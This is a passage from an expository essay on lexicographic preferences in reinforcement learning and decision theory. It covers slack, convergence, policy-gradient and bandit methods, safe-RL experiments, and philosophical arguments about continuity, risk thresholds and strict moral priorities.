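Suppose two actions have the same first-level value, 0.5, but the agent estimates them at 0.5003 and 0.4998. The algorithm keeps only the first action and never uses the second objective. More data makes the errors smaller, but the two estimates still differ. The agent therefore acts as if it had only one objective and broke ties at random.

Ties at zero are an exception. When the first objective counts rule violations and all estimates start at zero, two actions that never lead to a violation both keep estimates of exactly zero. So the problem is worst when every option carries some risk of a violation.

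The remedy is to allow some slack, so that the algorithm keeps every action whose estimated value is within a fixed distance of the best. With a slack of 0.01, it keeps both actions and uses the second objective to choose between them. Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, credit this relaxed form of lexicographic value iteration to a 2015 paper by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib.

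Slack applies at every step, so the losses can add up. Skalse and colleagues prove that with a slack of τ, the total loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ), and that it can be this large. Their example has a single state with two actions, one giving a reward of τ and the other 0. If τ is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, always taking the first action is worth 1, while taking the second action once and the first from then on is worth 0.99. The difference equals the slack, so the algorithm treats the two actions as tied at every step, and an agent that always takes the second action gets nothing. To limit the total loss to 0.01, the slack would have to be 0.0001.

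This bound is infinite if the first objective has no discounting, as under Safety First. Suppose that at each of 1,000 steps, a robot can choose a safe action or a shortcut with a 0.1% risk of disaster. With a slack of 0.001, it treats the two as equally safe at every step. If it always takes the shortcut, its total risk is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

### Slack and cycles

Slack can also make preferences cyclic. Suppose the slack is 0.01 and three actions have the following values.

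| Action | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.500 | 1 |
| Y | 0.494 | 2 |
| Z | 0.488 | 3 |

X and Y differ by 0.006 on the first objective, which is within the slack, so the second objective decides and the agent prefers Y. It prefers Z to Y for the same reason. But X and Z differ by 0.012, which is more than the slack, so the first objective decides and the agent prefers X to Z. These preferences violate transitivity, one of the axioms Hausner kept, so no lexicographic utility represents them.

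The algorithm can still choose when all three actions are available, because it compares each one with the best first-level value. X and Y are within 0.01 of that value, and the agent chooses Y because it has the higher second-level value of the two. If X becomes unavailable, the best first-level value falls to 0.494. Z is then within 0.01 of the best, and the agent chooses Z. The choice between Y and Z therefore depends on whether X is available, even though the agent doesn't choose X when it can.

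Slack also violates independence. The agent prefers X to Z, but mixing each half and half with the same third option shrinks the difference on the first objective to 0.006. The agent then chooses by the second objective and prefers the mixture with Z.

A designer can set the slack as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst actions instead of using a fixed amount. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) suggests this for an agent that minimises rule violations first and maximises reward second. Suppose three actions have 0, 0.2 and 1 expected violations and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. A slack of 10% is then 0.1 violations, so the agent chooses the first action. But if we add a fourth action with 10 expected violations, the slack grows to 1. The first three actions now count as tied on violations, so the agent chooses the third, which has the highest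 reward of the three but also the most violations.

Rounding avoids cycles because each action's rounded value is the same whatever we compare it with. If we round the first-level values to two decimal places, X gets 0.50 and both Y and Z get 0.49, so the order is X, Z, Y. However, rounding can split a true tie when the estimates fall on either side of a boundary, as 0.5049 and 0.5051 do. It also violates independence, because mixing brings values closer together and can make them round to the same number.

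### When does learning converge?

Skalse and colleagues prove that lexicographic Q-learning with slack converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under certain conditions. They assume finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and either that all discount factors are below 1 or that every policy eventually ends the run. The learning rates must shrink neither too fast nor too slowly, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. The slack must be positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the values of two actions in the same state.

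Taken literally, the last condition fails whenever two actions tie, because the smallest difference is then zero. But if no actions tie, the lower objectives never matter. The proof also works if we count only nonzero differences, which is presumably the intended meaning. Slack this small treats only exactly tied actions as equal, so it can't produce a cycle. In the example with X, Y and Z, the slack would have to be below 0.006.

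The designer usually can't know this smallest difference in advance, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. The penalties discussed earlier have the same problem, because they must be large when the smallest loss on the first objective is small.

One way around this is to reduce the slack gradually, but no faster than the errors in the estimates shrink. Suppose the errors are about 1/√n after n trials, which is about 0.01 after 10,000 trials. If the slack is 1/n, it has fallen to 0.0001 by then, and the agent treats equally good actions as different. If the slack is 1/n^¼, it is still 0.1, so the agent still treats them as tied. Skalse and colleagues expect a slow enough decrease to work in practice, but they don't prove it.

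The bound of τ/(1 − γ) holds for the first two objectives with any slack, but the third has no such bound. Suppose action A has values (0.5, 1, 10) and action B has values (0.495, 1.02, −1000). With a slack of 0.01, they tie on the first objective and B is better on the second, so the agent chooses B and loses 1,010 on the third.

The requirement to try everything infinitely often is a more serious problem for safety, because it includes trying the actions that lead to disaster. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms guarantee a safe policy in the limit, but not safety during learning. In the disaster example, option A has a 0.1% risk of disaster, so an agent that knows nothing about A needs about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Such an agent has to learn in a simulation, or somewhere the disaster does no lasting harm.

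### Adjusting the policy directly

Q-learning compares actions one by one, which is impractical when there are very many, for example when a robot can apply any force to each joint. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the parameters of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network, in the direction that increases the expected return fastest, which is called the gradient.

The policy-gradient method of Skalse and colleagues turns each higher objective into a constraint. Once the first return has settled at some level k₁, the agent maximises the second return while keeping the first at k₁ − τ or above. The algorithm increases the weight on the first return when that return is below this limit and decreases the weight when it is above. The agent is maximising a weighted sum at any moment, but the algorithm searches for the weight, so the designer doesn't have to know it. The algorithm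 trains all objectives at once but takes much smaller steps for the lower ones, so the higher ones nearly settle before the lower ones change much.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a learning method finds an optimum for one objective, its lexicographic version finds one for several, up to an error that depends on which policies the network can represent. For the version based on A2C, a common method, the proof guarantees only a local optimum and requires that every policy can get from any state to any other. It therefore doesn't cover environments where a disaster is permanent, unless a new run starts afterwards. The version based on PPO, another common method, finds a global optimum, but the proof covers only two-layer networks, and the error vanishes only as the networks become infinitely wide.

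In 2021, Ernst Moritz Hahn and colleagues studied objectives written as logical specifications, such as visiting a charging station again and again. Their agent maximises the probability of meeting the most important specification, then that of the next, and so on. They reduced the problem to one that ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can solve. This is compatible with the limits of scalar reward, because in a finite MDP, giving the more important specifications enough weight always makes the lexicographically best policy optimal.

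Skalse and colleagues tested their methods on random MDPs with 256 or 512 states and four actions, and found that learning time grew more slowly than the number of objectives. They also compared their lexicographic agents with three constrained methods on three simulated tasks, with ten runs each. The lexicographic agents minimised a safety cost first and maximised reward second.

In the first task, the agent balances a pole on a cart and is penalized for leaving a safe region. The Q-learning version earned about as much reward as ordinary algorithms. The policy-gradient versions reduced the penalty further but earned less reward, as we would expect under strict priority.

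The second task is to cross a large grid with unsafe squares, where the agent moves in a random direction 10% of the time. The Q-learning version was the safest method but earned no reward. It may have failed to learn, but an agent that correctly follows a strict priority on safety can also earn nothing. If every route to the goal passes next to an unsafe square, a random move could put the agent on it, so the agent should stay away from the goal. The policy-gradient versions earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the constrained methods.

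In the third task, a car has to cross a busy junction. With every method, the car collided about as often as one that acts at random, but it still learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms "fail gracefully" here by improving the second objective when the first is too hard. Someone who put safety first would probably prefer that the car stay out of the junction until it had learned to cross safely.

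### Removing the conflict between gradients

Another approach is to compute a gradient for each objective and remove the part of the lower-priority gradient that conflicts with the higher-priority one. Suppose a policy has two parameters, the first objective has gradient (1, 0) and the second has gradient (−1, 1). Following the second gradient would make the first objective worse. The closest direction that doesn't is (0, 1), which improves the second objective and, for small steps, leaves the first unchanged.

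Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, use a method of this kind and warn that it may be sensitive to noise in the gradients. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a random choice. Before each update, its algorithm picks a number N and considers only the N highest-priority objectives. Among the directions that lower none of these objectives, it moves in the one closest to the gradient of the Nth. If no such direction exists, it drops the Nth objective and tries again. The random choice ensures that the algorithm also trains on the highest-priority objectives.

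With exact gradients and small steps, this method can handle the objectives −x² and x, for which no fixed weight gives the right answer, x = 0. At x = 0 the first objective is flat, so the agent may increase x by a small step. The two gradients then conflict, so the agent follows only the first, which moves x back towards 0.

Noise brings back the problem of near-ties. Near x = 0, the first objective's gradient is so small that the agent often gets its sign wrong and lets the second objective push x up. If the noise in this gradient is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, x settles at about 0.04. The noise has the same effect as slack, except that nobody chose the amount.

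Qiu and colleagues tested their method, LPPG, on a square map with an obstacle between the start and the goals. The agent has to stay on the map, avoid the obstacle, reach a first goal and then reach a second, in that order of priority. They compared LPPG with Tercan and Prabhu's method (LPA) and the PPO version of Skalse and colleagues' method (LPPO). The table gives average returns over ten training runs of a million steps each. The best possible returns for the first two objectives are 100 and 0.

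| Method | Stay on map | Avoid obstacle | First goal | Second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 98 | 0 | 631 | 246 |
| LPPO | 100 | −10 | 753 | 382 |
| LPPG without the random choice | 98 | 0 | 199 | 604 |
| LPPG | 96 | 0 | 587 | 459 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that LPPG is best because it is the only method that completes all four tasks. But in strict lexicographic order it comes last, because it has the lowest return on the first objective. The same is true on their other two test tasks, one with a single goal and one with the two goals in reverse order. Returns on the first objective differ by at most 4 points out of 100, and Qiu and colleagues attribute the lost points to leftover exploration. Their judgement is sensible, but it again relies on slack, this time in the evaluation, because it treats 96 and 100 as a tie.

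The single-goal task gives some idea of how much return an agent gives up by following strict priorities. LPPG went around the obstacle and had an average return of 427 for reaching the goal. The other methods got between 704 and 740 but did not reliably avoid the obstacle. Some of this difference may come from training, since LPPG uses many of its updates only for the higher objectives.

Qiu and colleagues also used LPPG to train a simulated humanoid with 17 joint controls to stay upright first, move forward second and save effort third. They compared it with ordinary PPO, which maximised a weighted sum of the three, over five training runs of seven million steps each. LPPG moved forward more (108 against 62) and used less effort (16 against 27), but scored slightly lower on staying upright, its top priority (543 against 571). At 5 points per step, LPPG stayed up for about 109 steps and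 PPO for about 114. The gap is within the variation between runs, but it gives no sign that putting an objective first made the agent better at it.

Finding the direction for each update is quick when there are few objectives. With three objectives, Qiu and colleagues' algorithm took about 1 millisecond, while general-purpose solvers took 18 to 27 milliseconds. With 100 objectives, their algorithm took about 3 seconds, roughly the same as the fastest general-purpose solver.

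### Small grids with known rules

Zhang and colleagues use lexicographic value iteration with slack to plan a robot's route when the transition probabilities are known. The first objective is the cost of the worst single step, and the second is the total cost. The expected cost of the worst step is a linear utility over runs, so it fits Hausner's theorem. But it is not a sum of single-step rewards, so the state has to include the highest single-step cost so far.

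After one high-cost step, lower-cost steps no longer affect the first objective, so the robot can wander forever without reaching its goal. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the number of steps and give the robot a very large cost if it fails to arrive in time. In their first test, the limit is 200 steps and the cost of failure is a million. The state must then include the number of steps left, which has 201 possible values, as well as the worst cost so far, which has four (0, 20, 30 and 90), so the program needs 804 copies of each cell.

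In that test, the robot had to pass through one of two gateways, with penalties of 30 and 90, and it took the one with the lower penalty. In a second test, it also had to visit certain places in order and avoid an obstacle, and it again used the gateway with the lower penalty. Zhang and colleagues report one run of each test, with no averages or comparisons with other methods, so we can't tell how much longer the robot's routes became.

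The paper describes the mission as a strict requirement that the robot meets with probability one. But the robot can slip at every step, so in the first test no policy can guarantee arrival within 200 steps. The penalty for failure is also finite, at one million, so the robot can trade it against other penalties. It would accept an extra chance of failure of up to about 6 in 100,000 to avoid a gateway that raises the penalty of its worst step from 30 to 90.

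Alcaraz tested a simulated taxi on a 10 × 10 grid. The taxi learned one set of values for rule violations and another for reward. The rules forbade driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. A separate program decided when exceptions applied. After two million learning steps, the taxi earned a reward of 77 out of a possible 79 without breaking a rule. It missed the other two points because it couldn't predict exactly when the time of day would change.

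In a second version of the task, the taxi earned the best possible reward, 140.5, in an unexpected way. It waited until evening, when an exception allowed it to drive fast, because waiting didn't reduce its reward while it had no passenger. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. Strict priority doesn't prevent it, because the agent's first priority is to avoid recorded violations, and there were none.

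In a second grid, the taxi could take a shortcut across the pavement. With a slack of one violation, it took the shortcut and earned more reward than the strict version, which did not take it. Alcaraz doesn't report the reward figures for this test, so the amount of reward lost by obeying the rule strictly is unknown.

### Slack that shrinks with the evidence

The cycles came from a fixed slack that treated real differences as ties. An agent can avoid this by matching its slack to its uncertainty. *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among the same options, called arms, and there are no states.

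Their algorithm calculates a margin of error for each estimate. On the first objective, it removes an arm only if its estimate is more than two margins below the best. With a margin of 0.001, it keeps arms estimated at 0.5003 and 0.4998 and removes one estimated at 0.494. The margins shrink as the agent learns, so it eventually detects every real difference, but it is unlikely ever to mistake a true tie for a difference. The cycle among X, Y and Z can therefore last only until the agent can tell them apart.

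The second objective needs more slack. Suppose the agent has to choose between options A and B from the disaster example without knowing their risks. Until it learns that A is riskier, both remain candidates, and A looks far better on the second objective. If the agent removed B on that basis, it would permanently eliminate the correct option. The slack on the second objective must therefore allow for how much an arm can gain there by being slightly worse on the first.

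Xue and colleagues assume that this exchange rate has a known limit, w, so an arm can gain at most w on a lower objective for each unit it loses on a higher one. For A and B, w must be at least 999, the same as the break-even penalty. The objectives −x² and x have no such limit near zero, so the theory doesn't cover them. Where a limit exists, a weighted sum with large enough weights also picks the best arm, and Xue and colleagues use such a sum as a baseline. Both methods therefore have the same target but differ in how much they lose before finding it.

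This loss is called regret, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best arm. For both methods, Xue and colleagues prove upper bounds on regret that grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds and include a factor that depends on w. With two objectives and w = 999, the lexicographic method, which removes arms in order of priority, has a factor of about 1.4 for the first objective and 1,414 for the second. The weighted sum has a factor of 1,001 for both. The lexicographic method therefore has a far better guarantee for the first objective and a somewhat worse one for the second.

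The experiments do not show the same advantage. Xue and colleagues ran ten trials of 10,000 rounds on synthetic problems with three objectives. The weighted sum had the lowest regret on the second and third objectives. The lexicographic method had relatively high regret on the first. They attribute this partly to the 3,000 rounds it spent exploring, but the weighted sum explores for just as long. The lexicographic method took about 4 seconds per trial, against 228 for the weighted sum, but this has little to do with priorities. It is faster because it updates its estimates from the latest observation alone, while the weighted sum recalculates them from the whole history in every round.

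## Is it reasonable to have preferences that violate continuity?

An agent can put one aim strictly above another and still satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. Its preferences are then consistent, but they may be unwise. Critics say that almost nobody lives by such preferences and that anyone who did would make terrible choices.

### Everyday risks

Many people say that nothing could make up for their own death, yet they risk it for very little. In *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson gives the example of someone who has crossed a street, realises they dropped a £5 note on the other side, and goes back for it. A car might kill them, and at best they get £5 back. Someone who put survival strictly first would leave the note.

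This suggests that most people don't put survival strictly first, even if they say they do, but it doesn't show that doing so would be a mistake. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, point out that the question is whether it would be unreasonable to refuse such risks, not whether people usually take them. Stefánsson adds that people who cross the street may not think of the danger, in which case they haven't weighed it against the money.

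A long series of refusals is harder to defend. Suppose someone is offered $1 a million times, each time for accepting a one-in-a-trillion risk of death. If they always refuse, they give up $1 million to avoid a total risk of about one in a million. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that a single refusal may be reasonable even if a general policy of refusing isn't. But this reply isn't enough to defend strict priority, because an agent with lexicographic preferences would also refuse a single offer of $1 million for the same total risk.

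### When lower priorities never matter

Suppose a doctor can choose between two treatments for a painful disease. Treatment X kills one patient in a thousand and leaves the others in pain for life. Treatment Y cures the pain, but its risk of death is higher by one in a trillion. A doctor who puts survival strictly first has to choose X. If all eight billion people alive had the disease, choosing X for everyone would prevent 0.008 deaths on average and leave almost eight billion people in pain.

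The doctor couldn't even confirm that Y is riskier. If the death rate were one in a thousand, a trial would need more than 10²¹ patients to detect such a small difference. The choice would therefore depend on whatever slight evidence or guesswork made one estimate higher than the other.

Exact ties between risks are rare, because two risks drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being equal. An agent with strict priorities therefore nearly always acts as if it cared only about its first objective. The doctor prefers less pain to more, but this preference almost never affects which treatment a patient gets. The slack in learning algorithms avoids this problem, but only by giving up strict priority.

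In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith describes a moral version of the problem. Your friend is getting a headache, and you could drive to the pharmacy for painkillers. The drive has a one-in-100-million chance of killing someone. If preserving life has strict priority over relieving headaches, and staying at home carries no such risk, you should stay at home, no matter how many headaches the drive could cure.

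Lower priorities matter more when the first priority is to avoid a particular act. Someone who has vowed never to sign a false confession can be nearly certain that neither going for a walk nor making lunch will break the vow, and can choose between them on other grounds. Two actions rarely have exactly the same chance of leading to a death, so lower priorities would seldom matter if the first priority were to minimize that chance.

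### Money pumps

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends all four axioms of expected utility theory. He argues that an agent who violates completeness, transitivity or independence can end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even if it knows all the trades in advance. For continuity, he offers only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument".

His example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of death for the sake of the second candy bar. Because this person strictly prefers two bars to one, they should still prefer two bars if the second costs a small amount, say one cent. They also prefer one bar to any gamble between two bars and death. By transitivity, they would pay a cent to replace any such gamble with two bars for certain.

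The price stays the same however small the risk is. If the chance of death is one in a trillion, the person would almost certainly have got the two candy bars anyway, and is now one cent poorer. Gustafsson describes a similar trade in which an agent that wants a jackpot pays a fixed price for a chance of winning it, even if the chance is so small that the agent will almost certainly get nothing.

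However, neither agent is certain to lose. The cent buys a reduction in the risk of death, and the person values that reduction more than the cent. To conclude that the trade is irrational, Gustafsson needs a further principle, roughly that a rational agent doesn't pay a fixed amount when it is arbitrarily likely to get nothing in return. He concedes that this may be less plausible than the principle that rules out sure losses.

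He also concedes that infinite differences in preference might justify paying. The argument seems compelling to him if the agent has no such differences, or none that rationality allows. But as we saw earlier, an agent that violates continuity and satisfies the other three axioms always has such a difference. So the argument works against that agent only if we have another reason to think infinite differences are irrational.

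A true money pump for continuity doesn't seem possible. Gustafsson mentions an agent that first minimises the chance of the worst outcome, then the chance of the second worst, and so on. This agent satisfies the other three axioms, and no series of trades can lead it to a sure loss. The same is true of any agent that has a lexicographic utility and plans a finite series of choices. Independence ensures that the plan it ranks highest at the start still ranks highest at every later step. A plan that ends with the same goods and less money ranks below refusing all trades, so the agent never follows it.

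The remaining objection is that such preferences can require too large a sacrifice. If the difference between life and death is infinite, the agent should give up any finite amount of a lesser good to reduce the risk of death by one in a trillion. Gustafsson thinks this seems fanatical. As in the doctor's choice, this objection is a judgement about what is worth giving up, and it doesn't prove that the agent defeats its own aims.

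### From small losses to disaster

In 2001, the philosopher Larry Temkin described a series of yearly incomes that starts above $1 million and falls to zero one dollar at a time. For any three neighbouring incomes, some gamble between the highest and the lowest seems exactly as good as the middle one. But many people would not accept any risk of losing their whole income for a chance of one more dollar. Temkin argued that these two judgements conflict if we also accept transitivity and the principle that replacing a lottery prize with an equally good one does not change how good the lottery is.

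Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found that Temkin's proof was circular, because it assumed expected utility, which already implies continuity. They replaced it with a valid proof, which we can illustrate with four outcomes a, b, c and d, from best to worst. Suppose b is as good as a fair coin toss between a and c, and c is as good as a fair coin toss between b and d. If we replace c in the first toss with the second toss, we get a lottery that is as good as b and gives a with probability ½, b with ¼ and d with ¼.

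Each further outcome in the series halves the probability of the worst one but never reduces it to zero. So a person who accepts such gambles between neighbouring incomes must also accept some risk of having no income for a gain of at most one dollar. Stefánsson reaches a similar conclusion by replacing independence with the assumption that if the bad outcome of a gamble becomes slightly worse, a high enough chance of the good outcome can make up for it.

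An agent with lexicographic preferences accepts transitivity and the replacement of equally good prizes, so it has to reject continuity somewhere in the series. There must be some particular dollar that it would not risk for any chance of gaining another, and it is hard to see which dollar that could be. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz compare the series to the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap. They suspect the mistake is accepting continuity at every small step.

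Strict priority is easier to defend if the outcomes differ in kind, because the line between them is then obvious. Life and death seem to differ in this way. But we could shorten a life one minute at a time until almost nothing was left, and someone who puts a long life strictly above money would have to say which of those minutes no amount of money could make up for.

### Duties and the problem of risk

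Many philosophers have defended strict priorities, mostly with cases in which the consequences are certain. Huemer (2010) gives several examples in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. Immanuel Kant held that we must keep our promises whatever the consequences, and Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. On the usual reading, John Stuart Mill thought that intellectual pleasures are better than any quantity of merely sensory ones. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music.

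It is less clear what these views imply when an action only might violate the duty. Huemer discusses an example by Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, who raised this problem in 2006. A skier is about to cause several deaths, and the only way to prevent them is to kill him. We aren't sure whether he is endangering the others by accident, and Jackson and Smith assume that a strict moral rule forbids killing him if he is.

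Huemer asks the same question about Anscombe's rule. If any chance of innocence is enough to forbid punishment, courts can't punish anyone, because they are never certain of guilt. If the rule applies only when innocence is certain, it almost never applies. And if it applies above some probability of innocence, many acts that it permits individually can together create a risk that it forbids.

Lexicographic utility avoids one of these difficulties. Huemer observes that almost any action has some chance of breaking a promise we have forgotten, so if any chance is enough to make an action wrong, almost everything we do is wrong. An agent with a lexicographic utility instead chooses the action with the lowest chance of breaking a promise.

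Smith makes a similar point about a patient who will die without treatment. Three drugs would cure the disease, but they have fatal side effects with probabilities of 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. If death had a utility of minus infinity, all three drugs and doing nothing would have an expected utility of minus infinity. With a lexicographic utility, the first entries are −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001 for the drugs and −1 for doing nothing, so the doctor chooses the third drug.

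But ranking risks correctly doesn't make strict priority any less demanding. Huemer imagines a donor who can either help people whose lives are barely worth living or pay for artists' training. Almost anyone has some chance, however small, of producing a masterpiece if they are trained and paid to try. If masterpieces have strict priority, the donor should spend everything on art. Likewise, a court that gave strict priority to protecting innocent defendants would never convict anyone.

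Some philosophers hold that the strict duty forbids only intentional harm to innocent people, so harm that we foresee but don't intend may be permissible. A pilot who bombs a military target may be certain that he doesn't intend to kill civilians, even if he expects that some will die. If so, his risk of violating the duty is exactly zero, and he can decide what to do on other grounds. Huemer replies that people may not be certain of their own intentions. More importantly, someone can intend to harm a particular person without knowing whether that person is innocent, and so still risk violating the duty.

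Huemer concludes that the most straightforward solution is to give duties a large but finite weight. If violating a duty for certain has weight W, a probability p of violating it has weight p × W. A duty can then outweigh other considerations in all but extreme circumstances, while very small risks of violating it have very little weight. An expected utility maximiser with a large penalty for violating duties would decide the same way.

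### Thresholds

An agent can also keep strict priority but ignore very small risks. Smith develops a version of this idea, which he credits to Chad Lee-Stronach. The agent leaves out every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, adjusts the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and compares the vectors of expected utilities in lexicographic order. If the threshold is one in 50 million, the agent can ignore the chance of a fatal accident on the way to the pharmacy.

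This rule violates independence. Suppose the agent from the disaster example ignores risks below one in a million. Lottery X gives disaster with a probability of two in a million and good otherwise. The agent prefers plain for certain to X, because X's risk is above the threshold. Now mix each of them with plain, giving plain a weight of ¾. The mixture with X has a one in two million risk of disaster, which the agent ignores, and about a 25% chance of good. The other mixture is still plain for certain, so the agent's preference reverses and it now prefers the mixture with X.

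The threshold doesn't restore continuity either. When two lotteries both carry risks above it, the agent still refuses any increase in risk, whatever the gain. Learning algorithms instead apply slack to the difference between two options, which can violate transitivity as well.

With a threshold, whether a risk is permissible also depends on how we group it with other risks. Suppose a jury may not take more than a 5% risk of punishing an innocent person. If the limit applies to all its trials together, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent must be about 99% sure before it convicts anyone else, while a new jury need only be 95% sure. Huemer finds this implausible. If the limit applies to each trial separately, a million convictions, each with a 1% chance of error, are all permissible, although about 10,000 innocent people will be punished.

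We might instead limit the risk to each individual. Huemer tests this with a soldier who can end a just war in one of several ways, each of which would save many more lives than it took. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. If nobody may face a risk above 10%, he must destroy a city rather than shoot the brother, because each civilian's city has only a 10% chance of being chosen.

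Smith warns that a threshold can also make decision theory unstable. His example, with the arithmetic corrected, is a pile of 100 million identical-looking pills, one of which is poisoned while the rest cure headaches. The chance of picking the poisoned pill is one in 100 million, which is below the threshold, so the agent may give a friend a pill. But every other pill is equally unlikely to be picked, so if we treat each pill as a separate outcome, all the outcomes fall below the threshold and none are left to compare. Smith proposes judging whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how probable it is.

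Stefánsson considers a threshold for the size of the gain, where a person might accept some risk of catastrophe for a very large improvement but none for a small one. In his example, only the worst of ten outcomes, O₁, is catastrophic. The person would accept some risk of O₁ to get from O₃ to O₁₀, but none to get from O₃ to O₄. Many people would find this more reasonable than refusing every risk of catastrophe, which Stefánsson calls "too extreme".

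However, this view also conflicts with independence. Suppose O₄ is as good as a 10% chance of O₁₀ with O₃ otherwise, and O₃ is as good as a 99% chance of O₁₀ with O₁ otherwise. If we set the utility of O₃ at 0 and O₁₀ at 1, independence gives O₄ a utility of 0.1 and O₁ a utility of −99. The person should therefore accept up to about a 0.1% risk of O₁ to get from O₃ to O₄. Stefánsson doesn't regard this as a problem, because he rejects independence for other reasons.

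Someone who wants to keep completeness, transitivity and independence can't use either kind of threshold. They have to use either finite weights, which make every risk acceptable for a large enough chance of some gain, or strict priorities, under which the smallest difference in risk determines the choice.

### Do people have such preferences?

Blume and colleagues report that Marcel Richter thought continuity was perhaps assumed more because it simplifies the mathematics than because it describes behaviour. Three choices can show that someone's preferences violate transitivity, but no finite number can show that they violate continuity, because someone who refuses a gamble with a one-in-a-billion risk of death might still accept it if the risk were one in a trillion.

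This makes surveys about the value of nature hard to interpret. Economists describe an environmental good, such as a wetland, and ask people how much they would pay to protect it or how much compensation they would accept for its loss. Some people refuse to name any amount. Their refusal alone doesn't show whether they put nature strictly above money, distrust the proposed scheme, believe that whoever caused the damage should pay for it, or object to putting a price on nature at all.

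Someone who gives nature strict priority over everything money can buy would sell their car to save one more square metre of a wetland. A person who would not sell the car does not give nature strict priority, even if they would accept no sum for the loss of the wetland. Their refusal of compensation may instead express a duty not to sell nature, which is compatible with limits on what they would spend to protect it.

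Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives that can't be traded off against each other may be uncommon in practice. They describe one example as common and practical, in which reaching a goal takes priority over saving time. But a courier who took this priority literally would spend an extra year on a delivery to raise the chance of success by one in a trillion.
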